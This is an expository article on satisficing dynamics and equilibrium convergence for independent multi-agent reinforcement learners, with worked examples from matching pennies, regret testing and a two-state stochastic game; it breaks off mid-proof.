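# Independent learners and subjective equilibria: what satisficing dynamics say about AI systems trained without coordination

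## Independent learners, satisfaction and equilibrium: the background

An independent learner is an agent that learns how to act from its own observations, actions and rewards, without seeing what other agents do or what rules they follow. The term is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Many real systems work this way. For example, two shops' pricing programs affect each other's profits, but neither program can read the other's code, and both may be revising their prices at the same time.

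When several such learners adapt at once, their behaviour may never settle, or may settle on a bad outcome. A series of theorems gives conditions under which it does settle. Typically, each agent keeps its way of acting as long as that seems good enough, and otherwise searches at random for another. The group can then reach an equilibrium, a state that no agent has reason to leave. In some of the results, the agents only believe that they have no reason to leave, and they may be mistaken. Understanding these theorems requires a few definitions from game theory, one learning algorithm and an idea from 1950s economics.

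### Games, policies and equilibria

A game in the mathematical sense consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a reward for each player at every combination of actions. In a small example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward listed in a table for that pair of actions.

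| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Row plays B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Row plays C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In this game it amounts to three probabilities, one per action. Write π_i for player i's policy, π_−i for everyone else's, and R_i for player i's expected reward. Then π_i is an ε-best response to π_−i if no other policy would bring player i more than ε extra:

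R_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ R_i(π′_i, π_−i) − ε, for every policy π′_i

Suppose the column player always plays C. The row player's best reply is C, which earns 4. A row player who plays C 90% of the time and A the rest earns 3.6 on average, 0.4 less than the best reply, so that policy is an ε-best response for any ε of 0.4 or more. An ε-equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which every policy is an ε-best response to the others. When ε is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium.

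The table has three equilibria without randomisation: both players on A, both on B, or both on C, worth 10, 6 and 4. Players at C could more than double their reward by moving to A together, but C is still an equilibrium because neither gains by moving alone. The size of ε also matters. If ε is 6, a row player on B facing a column player on C counts as an equilibrium even though both earn nothing, because the row player could gain only 4 by switching and the column player only 6.

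A stochastic game stretches this over many steps. The players observe a state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action together determine everyone's rewards and the probabilities of each possible next state. A stationary policy gives action probabilities for each state and ignores how play got there. Later rewards count for less: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a player's value from a starting state s is the expected sum

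V_i(s) = E( r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … )

where r_t is the player's reward at step t. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, require an ε-best response to come within ε of the best attainable value from every starting state.

### Q-learning and its moving target

An agent rarely knows the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single agent, gets round this by keeping a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step the agent has seen a reward r and a next state s′, and it adjusts one entry:

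Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The term r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) is a fresh estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state's highest-rated action. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the fresh one. In a game with one state and no future rewards to consider, such as the one in the table above, the formula simplifies to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)). If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, Q(a) becomes 2.8.

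For a single agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate slowly. Choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state is then optimal. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings. Current systems that replace the table with a neural network therefore lack such a guarantee.

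The guarantee still holds if all the other agents keep stationary policies. Their behaviour then becomes part of the rewards and transition probabilities, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose optimal policies are exactly its best responses. Garrido-Merchán states this as an exact result and adds that every run of simultaneous learning violates the stationarity assumption. In the table, action A is worth −3.33 on average to the row player while the column player explores uniformly at random, 10 once the column player settles on A, and −20 if the column player settles on B instead. The correct value for the row player's estimate therefore changes with the column player's policy, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it came from a combination of policies that the agents no longer use. Researchers call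 this the nonstationarity or moving-target problem.

The problem also affects where learners end up. Against a partner who is still exploring, A averages −3.33, B averages −4.67 and C averages 1.33, so C looks best, and it looks best to the partner too. Two independent Q-learners that act on these early estimates settle on C and receive 4 each round, whereas a single controller choosing both actions would have gone straight to the pair that yields 10.

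### What it helps to see

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compares independent learners with joint-action learners. After each round, an independent learner records its own action and its reward, while a joint-action learner records everyone's actions and the reward. The joint-action learner estimates the reward for each combination of actions and weights it by the combination's estimated probability, based on how often each partner has used each action.

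The extra information helped surprisingly little. In one experiment, two agents each received a reward of 10 if they chose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise, and both increasingly favoured actions with higher estimated values. Over 100 trials, the independent learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two equilibria about half the time, and the joint-action learners did only somewhat better. A joint-action learner reduces its beliefs to one expected value per action before it chooses, and that value is close to what an independent learner estimates directly.

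Seeing the others' actions helps an agent when it changes how the agent explores. Claus and Boutilier also studied a game with two equilibria worth 10, one worth 2, and a penalty when the agents aimed for different equilibria worth 10. With ordinary exploration, learners sometimes got stuck at 2. A joint-action learner stuck there still has a separate entry for each combination worth 10. In preliminary experiments, agents that favored actions with a high best case, tempered by their beliefs about the partner, reached one of the best equilibria every time. Claus and Boutilier saw little that could be done for independent learners, which don't record which combination produced which reward.

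Claus and Boutilier also argued that in fully cooperative repeated games both types of learner converge to some equilibrium, if exploration fades in the right way. So learners can still converge when the other agents are learning too, even though convergence is no longer guaranteed in general. But they doubted that this result would be of much practical use in complicated games, because as exploration fades, each late correction takes longer than the one before.

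### Satisficing

Many learning rules push an agent towards higher reward at every update, but when all agents follow such a rule at once, their updates can cycle. Suppose the row player plays A and the column player plays C, so both earn 0. The row player's best response is C, and the column player's is A. If both switch at the same moment, they earn 0 again, and the next switch returns them to their original actions.

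A different approach goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers satisfice, meaning that they search only until they find an option that is good enough. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe Simon's model as having two elements, search and an aspiration level, which is the minimum the agent will accept. The aspiration level can change, so an agent who keeps meeting unacceptable options may lower it.

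In 2021 Yongacoglu and colleagues borrowed Simon's word for a class of update rules. An update rule takes the current joint policy and returns one agent's next policy. The rule is ε-satisficing if it meets a single condition:

if π_i is an ε-best response to π_−i, then agent i's next policy is again π_i

Game theorists also call this pattern win-stay, lose-shift. An ε-satisficing path is a sequence of joint policies in which any agent that is ε-best-responding at one step keeps its policy at the next. A path that reaches an ε-equilibrium therefore stays there, because every agent is ε-best-responding.

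This is a more demanding standard than Simon's, whose agent can stop searching without knowing what the best option would have been. An ε-satisficing agent has to compare its performance with the best it could do against the others' current policies, and that comparison shifts whenever another agent changes its policy. Q-learning can estimate this best value if the others keep their policies fixed. Let Q* be the values to which the estimates then converge. The agent is ε-best-responding exactly when V_i(s) ≥ max_a Q*(s, a) − ε in every state s. It can check this without seeing anyone else's actions, though in practice it has only estimates of both sides of the inequality.

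The definition does not constrain an unsatisfied agent, which may move to a best response, draw a new policy at random, pick a worse policy, or keep the one it has. In the table, this freedom is enough to end the cycle. For any ε below 4, both players are unsatisfied at every mismatched pair of actions. If each then draws one of the three actions at random, they match with probability 1/3, and once matched they stay. The pair needs three draws on average and is equally likely to settle at 10, 6 or 4.

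*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proved that in every finite one-shot game, from every starting point, some satisficing path with ε = 0 reaches a Nash equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are players. The construction is counterintuitive because the unsatisfied players change policy in ways that leave them unsatisfied and also make at least one satisfied player unsatisfied. Repeating this may leave nobody satisfied, and then all the players are free to switch to an equilibrium together. Otherwise, the process reaches a point where no such change is possible, and the proof shows that the unsatisfied players can then reach an equilibrium while the satisfied players keep their policies.

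A mathematician who constructs such a path chooses every move with full knowledge of the game, but a real learner has to find the path by random search, which may take very long. The existence results also don't cover all games. In 2021, Yongacoglu and colleagues showed that ε-satisficing paths to ε-equilibrium exist in stochastic games with two players, and in symmetric stochastic games with any number of players. The 2024 work did not settle the question for general stochastic games with three or more players, or for one-shot games when ε is small but above 0.

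Restricting what unsatisfied agents may try can leave them with no satisficing path to equilibrium. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) contains a two-player game with exactly one equilibrium in unrandomised actions. Players who may not randomise can never reach it from four of the action pairs. At each of these pairs, exactly one player is satisfied, so the satisficing condition requires that player to keep the same action. When the other player changes action, either that player remains unsatisfied or becomes satisfied while the partner becomes unsatisfied. Reaching the equilibrium would require both players to change actions at once, which the condition rules out because one of them is always satisfied.

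### Optimal by one's own model

Independent learners ignore the other agents. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, interpret this as a belief about how the environment works, which may be false. An agent can act optimally given such a belief and still do badly. Suppose that the column player in the table plays A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, and that the row player assumes all rounds are alike. The row player's long-run average payoffs are −5 for A, −7 for B and 0 for C. These averages are correct, but they make C look best, so the row player earns 0 forever, although following the alternation would earn 10 and 6 in turn. More data of the same sort would only confirm the estimates. In a subjective equilibrium, every agent does its best according to its own model, whether or not the model is right. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an early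 definition, and subjective Q-equilibrium is a later version for Q-learners. An objective equilibrium requires each agent to do its best given the true rules and the others' true policies.

### Five questions for any group of learners

The answers to five questions determine whether a convergence theorem applies to a particular group of learners and how useful it is if it does. The questions make sense both for two people playing matching pennies and for language-model agents working in a company.

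1. What does each agent observe? It may see the whole state or a part of it, and it may or may not see the others' actions. If the others act on memories that the agent cannot see, it faces a partly hidden problem even when their policies never change.

2. What makes an agent change its policy? In a satisficing rule the trigger is a shortfall of more than ε. Other learners adjust a little after every reward, whether or not they are already doing well.

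3. Do the others hold still meanwhile? Estimates of the best available return mean little if the other policies shift during the measurement. Some algorithms therefore include exploration phases, long blocks of play in which every agent keeps its policy fixed.

4. Where does play come to rest? The answer may be an objective equilibrium, a subjective one, or nowhere. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up the last possibility and looks for an equilibrium property that the path of play can satisfy even if the policies never converge.

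5. How good is the resting place? The equilibria in the table run from 4 to 10, so convergence alone settles little. An agent's own return can mislead as well. In a two-state contest that Garrido-Merchán calculates, one player collects 6.71 against a particular opponent, but could guarantee itself only 4.74 against an opponent who played well.

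## Matching pennies: two players who search at random until satisfied

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. If the sides agree, the matcher earns 1 and the mismatcher loses 1. If they differ, the mismatcher earns 1 and the matcher loses 1. Let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads and q the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher's expected reward is then

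(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and the mismatcher's is the negative of that. In the only Nash equilibrium both players show heads half the time. Each earns 0 on average, which is also the most that either can guarantee against a good opponent.

Players who always switch to a best response never settle. Suppose both start on heads. The mismatcher is losing and switches to tails, so the matcher switches to tails as well. The mismatcher then goes back to heads, the matcher follows, and after four switches both are back on heads.

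### Why smooth adjustment fails

Replacing the jumps with gradual adjustment does not, in general, ensure that players reach the equilibrium. A dynamic is called uncoupled if each player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled dynamic converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. The result covers deterministic, smooth rules in which a player's direction of movement depends on everyone's current policies and the player's own payoffs.

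Matching pennies illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a smooth uncoupled rule did lead to equilibrium in every game of this type. When q is exactly 0.5, the matcher earns 0 whatever p is. If the mismatcher earned 2 instead of 1 for winning with heads, the only equilibrium would be p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, and the rule would have to leave both players at rest there. But the matcher's payoffs are the same in both games, and the matcher's rule cannot depend on the mismatcher's payoffs. So the matcher must also stay at p = 0.6 when q = 0.5 in ordinary matching pennies. The same argument works for every other p between 0 and 1.

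It follows that, close to equilibrium, the matcher's speed depends on how far the mismatcher is from 0.5 and not on how far the matcher is. The reverse holds for the mismatcher. Write x = p − 0.5 and y = q − 0.5. To a first approximation,

speed of x = b·y and speed of y = c·x

for some constants b and c. Neither player has a term that pulls its own policy back towards 0.5. If b and c have the same sign, some small displacements grow. If they have opposite signs, as one would expect here, the players circle the equilibrium.

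A circling pair might still move slowly towards the equilibrium because of effects that the approximation leaves out. A game with three players in a ring avoids this uncertainty. Suppose Ann wants to match Bob, Bob wants to match Carol, and Carol wants to mismatch Ann. By the same reasoning, near equilibrium Ann's speed depends only on Bob's policy, Bob's only on Carol's, and Carol's only on Ann's. The growth rates of small displacements are then the three cube roots of the product of the three constants. Unless that product is zero, at least one of these roots has a positive real part, so play moves away from the equilibrium.

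In 2023 Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove extended the impossibility to continuous dynamics that need not be uncoupled. For some games, every such dynamic has a starting point from which play does not reach Nash equilibrium. Knowing the other players' payoffs therefore does not guarantee that play will reach equilibrium if the rule is continuous and deterministic.

Memory helps more. In the dynamics that Hart and Mas-Colell studied, only each player's current policy evolves. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, let players carry additional variables, such as a lagged record of recent payoffs that they can use to forecast payoffs. In matching pennies, players who respond to a forecast turn back earlier, and the circle becomes an inward spiral. Toonsi and Shamma proved that, under a mild regularity condition, any isolated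 equilibrium in which everyone uses every action can attract some uncoupled dynamic of this kind. The dynamic still works if the payoffs change slightly.

This holds only for play that starts near the equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games such that any dynamic that learns the mixed equilibrium of one cannot learn the other's, so no single dynamic works for every game. This second limit seems more serious for a designer who doesn't know which game the agents will face.

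### Regret testing, step by step

Random search avoids the obstacle differently, because it is neither deterministic nor smooth. Hart and Mas-Colell found in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that uncoupled players can reach a Nash equilibrium if they experiment at random and have some memory. Remembering the last two rounds is enough in games that have an equilibrium without randomisation, but matching pennies has no such equilibrium.

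Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, found a rule that handles such games with even less information. They call it radically uncoupled because a player doesn't use the opponent's payoffs or actions, and doesn't need to know that there is an opponent.

1. The player draws a policy at random and keeps it for a long block of rounds.

2. In a small, randomly chosen share of those rounds, the player sets the policy aside and tries an action picked at random.

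3. At the end of the block, the player computes the average reward from ordinary rounds and the average reward from the experiments with each action. The regret for an action is its experimental average minus the ordinary average.

4. If no regret exceeds a tolerance τ, the player keeps the policy for the next block. Otherwise the player draws a new policy at random, from a distribution that gives every region of the policy space some chance.

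In a one-shot game, some single action is always a best response, so the largest regret estimates the player's shortfall, the difference between the best available reward and the reward the player is getting. Apart from errors in that estimate, regret testing is an ε-satisficing rule with ε equal to τ. Both policies stay fixed within each block while the players estimate their regrets.

The table gives the true shortfalls at four points in matching pennies.

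| Matcher's chance of heads | Mismatcher's chance of heads | Matcher's shortfall | Mismatcher's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At heads-heads, only the mismatcher is free to move. If it switches to its best response, tails, play moves to the second row, where only the matcher is free to move, and the cycle continues from there. Suppose the mismatcher draws 40% heads instead. The matcher, still on heads, now earns −0.2 and could earn 0.2 with tails. The mismatcher earns 0.2 and could earn 1. For any ε below 0.4, both are unsatisfied, and both may jump to playing heads half the time in the next step.

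The players cannot avoid a detour like this. With ε = 0, they can reach the equilibrium only by both changing policy in the same step. If the matcher were already playing heads half the time, every policy would earn the mismatcher 0, so the mismatcher would be satisfied and would have to keep its current policy. The same holds with the roles exchanged. So both players must be unsatisfied just before the final step, which cannot happen if one of them has just made a best response.

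Random draws find the detour easily. With ε = 0.1, any q between 0.05 and 0.475 leaves both players unsatisfied when the matcher plays heads. A uniform draw of q falls in that range 42.5% of the time.

### How long the search takes

The joint jump is much less likely to succeed. With a tolerance of 0.1, about 1% of policy pairs are ε-equilibria. If both players draw uniformly, they need about a hundred joint draws on average to find one, plus the blocks in which only one of them moves.

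Each block must also be long enough for players to judge reliably how well they are doing. Suppose a block has 10,000 rounds and players experiment in 2% of them. Each action then gets about 100 experiments, and its average reward has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the tolerance. Even at the exact equilibrium, in nearly half of all blocks at least one player would wrongly conclude that it was doing badly and draw a new policy. With 200,000 rounds per block, the standard error falls to about 0.02 and these errors become very rare, but the search takes more than 20 million rounds, even though the game has only two players and two actions.

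Halving the tolerance makes the target about a quarter of the size and requires about four times as many experiments per block, so the total number of experiments grows roughly sixteenfold. In larger games, the target shrinks further with each additional probability the players have to get right.

Foster and Young proved that, in any finite two-person game, suitable settings bring play arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium behaviour period by period. With fixed settings, an unlucky block will eventually dislodge the players, and they will have to search again. Near equilibrium, though, their satisfaction is justified, because their experiments measure what each could earn against the opponent's actual policy. They settle at an objective equilibrium (up to the tolerance), even though neither player knows what produces its rewards.

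### Why every finite game has a path

Foster and Young's convergence argument for two-player games already relied on satisficing paths, though the term came later. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that every finite one-shot game has such a path to equilibrium, with ε = 0, and their proof generalises the detour through 40% heads.

The unsatisfied players first change their strategies in ways that leave more players unsatisfied, until no such change is possible. In matching pennies, one such change from heads-heads leaves both players unsatisfied, and a second move takes them to the equilibrium.

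The process can also stop while some players are still satisfied, because every available change either leaves them all satisfied or satisfies a player who was unsatisfied. This can happen, for example, when a satisfied player's action is best whatever the others do. When the process stops this way, the proof takes three steps.

1. Fix the policies of the satisfied players. The others now face a smaller game among themselves, and by Nash's theorem that game has an equilibrium. Call the resulting joint policy z. At z, all the previously unsatisfied players are satisfied.

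2. Approach z through joint policies at which those players are all still unsatisfied. Along the way, every player who was satisfied at the start must remain so, since otherwise the group could have continued to grow.

3. A player's shortfall changes continuously with the policies. The satisfied players have a shortfall of exactly 0 all the way along the approach, so they have a shortfall of 0 at z too. Everyone is satisfied there, and z is an equilibrium of the whole game.

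For the second step, we must show that such an approach to z exists. Suppose it doesn't. Then at every joint policy near z that the unsatisfied players could reach, at least one of them is satisfied. Take a joint policy w at which the unsatisfied players use all of their actions with positive probability, close enough to the policy where the process stopped that they are all still unsatisfied. On the straight line from z to w, a single one of these players must be satisfied at infinitely many points near z.

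At each of those points, that player uses every action and is still best-responding, so all its actions must give the same reward. The difference in reward between two actions is a polynomial in the position along the line, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. The player's actions therefore give the same reward at w too, so the player is satisfied there. This contradicts the choice of w as a point where nobody in this group was satisfied.

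This is consistent with the impossibility results because the moves in the construction are generally discontinuous, and choosing them requires knowing the whole game, including everyone's payoffs.

### From a path to a search

The theorem alone guarantees very little for players who draw policies at random. An exact mixed equilibrium is a single point in a continuum, and a random draw has probability zero of landing on a given point. To choose an equilibrium deliberately, the players would have to compute one, which can be prohibitively hard in large games.

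The theorem removes one reason to expect failure. Some games have no best-response path to equilibrium, so an algorithm designed to follow best responses cannot succeed in them however long it runs. A satisficing rule does not have this limitation. Under it, each player can also check alone whether to stop, whereas a rule under which everyone redraws until all are satisfied at once would require each player to know whether the others were satisfied. Yongacoglu and colleagues suggest that algorithms could alternate between ordinary improvement and periods of random or deliberately worse moves, perhaps when they detect a cycle. They offer this as a design principle but give no guarantee that it converges.

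Setting ε above 0 makes it possible for random draws to land on an ε-equilibrium, but it also means that a player who is close to a best response may no longer move. In matching pennies, the two effects balance. Starting from heads-heads, the mismatcher can leave both players unsatisfied if ε is below 2/3. If ε is 2/3 or more, the mismatcher can show heads a third of the time, which leaves each player with a shortfall of exactly 2/3. This is an ε-equilibrium, even though the matcher always shows heads and loses an average of 1/3 per round.

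The proof above fails for ε > 0 in asymmetric games with three or more players, because its polynomial argument relies on players being indifferent between their actions, and players within ε of a best response need not be. A revision of *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* that cites work from 2026 still lists as open whether ε-satisficing paths exist in such games.

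A convergent procedure for many players has existed for much longer, but it does not strictly obey the satisficing condition. Germano and Lugosi modified regret testing so that, if every player uses it, the players' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Players still use only their own past payoffs, and in one variant they need not know that other players exist. Even a satisfied player occasionally draws a new policy, so no player can permanently keep the group from reaching an equilibrium. The players also make their tests stricter over time to avoid being repeatedly dislodged from equilibrium.

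In the working paper's abstract, the result covered general finite games. The published version, *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, limits it to generic games, excluding those with certain exact coincidences among the payoffs. The result is about where play ends up, and gives no reason to expect play to get there quickly.

### When players cannot randomise

If players use only unrandomised actions, the search space is finite. Suppose that satisfied players keep their action and unsatisfied ones draw a new action uniformly at random. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* proves that play then converges to an equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting point if and only if a satisficing path to equilibrium exists from every starting point. The existence of paths is sufficient because, within some fixed number of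 rounds, the players follow one with probability at least ρ > 0. The probability that they are still searching after m such stretches is therefore at most (1 − ρ)^m, which goes to zero as m grows, although ρ may be tiny.

Matching pennies fails this test because it has no equilibrium in unrandomised actions. At each of the four outcomes, exactly one player is unsatisfied, so the search never ends. Other games are more favourable, and the following one shows what random search adds to self-interested improvement. The row player's reward is listed first.

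| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The four cells at the lower right form a game much like matching pennies. Players who switch only to better actions will cycle among these cells and never reach the outcome worth 9 to each, because the first to leave would drop to 0. A satisficing player may make that move. From Middle and Centre, the unsatisfied column player can try Left and earn 0. The row player is then unsatisfied too, because Top would earn 9 against Left, and switching to Top brings both players to the top left.

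In two-player games, such an escape is always possible if some equilibrium is strict for at least one player, meaning that any other action would give that player a strictly lower payoff. With three players, strictness is not enough. The same work gives a three-player game in which the only unrandomised equilibrium is strict and gives each player a payoff of 9, but no satisficing path leads there from any outcome at which exactly two players are satisfied. Whenever the remaining player finds a satisfactory action, exactly one of the others becomes unsatisfied, so there are again exactly two satisfied players. With finitely many actions, these negative results also hold for any sufficiently small positive ε, because such a small tolerance doesn't change who is satisfied.

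Randomised policies give matching pennies the equilibrium it otherwise lacks. They also create intermediate positions, such as 40% heads, from which both players can move. An agent that can represent only a limited set of policies may lose both the equilibrium and these intermediate positions.

### Settling for an aspiration level

Some learning rules compare rewards with a benchmark taken from the player's own experience, which is closer to Herbert Simon's original idea than regret testing is. In trial-and-error learning, introduced by the economist H. Peyton Young, a content player remembers an action and the reward it usually brings, and occasionally tries a different action. If the new action brings a higher reward, the player adopts it. If the usual reward falls and stays low, the player becomes discontented and searches at random.

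Related rules have been designed for different goals, including high total welfare and efficient coordination. Chasparis (2025) notes in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* that most earlier work on these rules assumed players observe their rewards without noise. In the exception he names, all players hold their actions fixed during common exploration phases so that the noise averages out. He considers such synchronisation undesirable in a fully distributed system, where the agents may have no way to arrange it.

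His own rule has no exploration phases. Each player keeps a probability for every action and an aspiration level, which is a slow running average of its rewards. After each round the player raises the probability of the action it has just used:

new probability = old probability + η·φ·(1 − old probability)

Here η is a small step size and φ is the strength of the reinforcement. If the reward is at least as high as the aspiration level, φ equals the reward. If the reward is lower, φ is reduced in proportion to the disappointment but never falls to zero. Suppose a player chooses an action that had probability 0.5 and earns 3, with a step size of 0.1. With an aspiration level of 3, the probability rises to 0.65. With an aspiration level of 4 and a penalty of 2 per unit of disappointment, φ is 1 and the probability rises only to 0.55. Because each reward shifts the probabilities only slightly,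 random noise tends to average out. Players also tremble, which means that with a small probability they choose an action uniformly at random.

Chasparis proved that, if all rewards are positive and the noise and step size are small enough, then as trembles become rare, play spends almost all of its time near states in which each player uses a single action and has an aspiration level that approximately matches what that action earns. The result holds for any number of players and actions, but it does not show that these states are Nash equilibria. A companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), characterises which of these states persist in weakly acyclic games, where a series of self-improving moves leads from any starting point to an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

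Matching pennies lies outside that class, and under the weaker notion of satisfaction a player there can become satisfied with losing. Adding 2 to every reward makes them all positive, so the winner of a round earns 3 and the loser 1. If both players keep playing heads, the mismatcher loses every round. If this continues long enough, its aspiration level falls to 1 and the losing action satisfies it. A regret tester in the same position would find that tails earns 2 more and would change its policy at the end of the block. The aspiration learner has to wait for a tremble to learn what tails would earn.

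After enough trembles, play moves to another pair of actions and stays there for a while. If the two players use the same settings, play spends a quarter of its time at each of the four pairs in the long run, because the game is symmetric. Each player therefore shows heads about half the time, as in equilibrium, but at almost any given moment both players are following predictable policies and one of them is losing.

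## A two-state game: Q-learners who cannot see each other's actions

Regret testing suits games that repeat unchanged, because a player can judge an action by the reward it brings in the same round. In a stochastic game, an action can bring a high reward now and still lead to a state in which everyone's rewards are low. A satisficing learner therefore has to estimate long-run value, and an independent learner has to do so without seeing what the others do.

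Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *An Independent Learning Algorithm for a Class of Symmetric Stochastic Games*, gave an algorithm for learners who cannot see each other's actions. Later versions, titled *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, add a theorem about two players. The test game has two players, two states and two actions. In one state, the players gain by coordinating. The other is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The discount factor is 0.8, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

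Each agent sees the full state but knows neither the reward table nor the transition probabilities.

### How the agents learn

The algorithm divides time into exploration phases. Arslan and Yüksel introduced these phases in 2017 to adapt the long blocks used in regret testing to games with changing states. All policies stay fixed within a phase, so Q-learning works as it does for a single agent.

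Agents choose their policies from a finite grid. In the two-state game, a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. A grid with these probabilities spaced 1% apart contains up to 101 × 101 = 10,201 policies. Every policy on the grid must give each action a positive probability, as Q-learning requires.

After each step of a phase, the agent updates its Q-table in the usual way, with a learning rate of 1/n, and also updates a table of state values:

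V(s) ← V(s) + (1/m) ( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) )

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s during this phase, and m is the number of times it has visited s. The Q-table estimates what a best response would earn. The V-table uses the next state's value under the agent's current policy, so it estimates what that policy earns. The agent can learn both at once without playing the best response.

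At the end of the phase, the agent runs the satisficing test on its estimates, with a small allowance d for error. To pass, it needs, in every state s,

V(s) ≥ max_a Q(s, a) − ε − d

Suppose ε is 2 and d is negligible. An agent estimates that its policy is worth 20 from the coordination state and 14 from the dilemma state, while the best attainable values according to its Q-table are 21.5 and 16.5. The shortfalls are 1.5 and 2.5. The second exceeds ε, so the agent is unsatisfied, even though it passes the test in the coordination state.

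A satisfied agent keeps its policy. An unsatisfied agent draws a new one uniformly from the grid with probability e, and otherwise applies the designer's update rule, such as a small step towards higher reward. Then all agents reset their tables and the next phase begins. The random draws are enough for the convergence theorem, and the designer's rule is meant to speed up the search.

The allowance d is hard to set. On a finite grid, every policy that fails the ε standard misses it by at least some minimum amount. If d is half that minimum and every estimate is accurate to within a quarter of it, no agent misjudges whether it is ε-best-responding. But the minimum depends on the rewards and transition probabilities, which the agents do not know, and it may be tiny on a fine grid.

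### A growing group of imitators

Random search can succeed only if a satisficing path exists. Symmetric stochastic games always have one, for any ε ≥ 0.

A game is symmetric if all players have the same actions and the same discount factor, and if swapping the players' actions swaps their rewards and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, but matching pennies isn't, because one player wants to match and the other wants to differ.

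The proof relies on the fact that two players who use the same policy in a symmetric game are either both satisfied or both unsatisfied. Swapping them changes nothing, so they earn the same and could gain the same by deviating.

The group consists of an arbitrarily chosen player and everyone else who uses that player's policy. If the players are already at an ε-equilibrium, there is nothing to do. Otherwise at least one player is unsatisfied, and the group can grow in one of two ways.

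- If the group's members are satisfied, then the unsatisfied player is outside the group. That player copies the group's policy and joins.

- If the group's members are unsatisfied, they are all free to move. They switch together to the policy of some outsider, who thereby joins them without moving.

Neither move changes the policy of a satisfied player, so the path is a satisficing path. Each step adds at least one player to the group. If the players never reach an ε-equilibrium along the way, they all end up with the same policy. Since that shared policy is not an ε-equilibrium, they are all unsatisfied and can switch together to any ε-equilibrium. With N players, the path takes at most N steps.

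In a small example that shows both moves, three ice-cream vendors each choose one of three beaches, worth 12, 8 and 7 a day. Vendors on the same beach share its value equally, and ε = 0.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Who is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beach 1, earns 12 | Beach 2, earns 4 | Beach 2, earns 4 | Ann |
| Bob copies Ann | Beach 1, earns 6 | Beach 1, earns 6 | Beach 2, earns 8 | Carol |
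| Ann and Bob copy Carol | Beach 2, earns 2.67 | Beach 2, earns 2.67 | Beach 2, earns 2.67 | Nobody |
| All three jump | Beach 1, earns 12 | Beach 2, earns 8 | Beach 3, earns 7 | Everyone |

Bob could have reached the equilibrium in one step by going straight to the third beach. The proof's route is longer and passes through the worst outcome in the table, but it works in every symmetric game, including those where sensible-looking moves cycle through the same outcomes.

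Imitation is also useful for designing algorithms, because a player who imitates only adopts policies that another player already has. The same proof therefore works on a finite grid of policies, provided that all players use the same grid and it contains at least one ε-equilibrium. A fine enough grid always contains one if ε is above 0.

### Two players without symmetry

Players with different actions or interests cannot usefully imitate each other. Another argument covers every two-player stochastic game when ε is above 0.

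If both players are satisfied, they are already at an equilibrium, and if neither is, they can move to one in a single step. In the remaining case, one player, Ann, is satisfied and the other, Bob, is not. Suppose first that Bob has a policy that would leave both of them unsatisfied. He switches to it, and then both move to an equilibrium.

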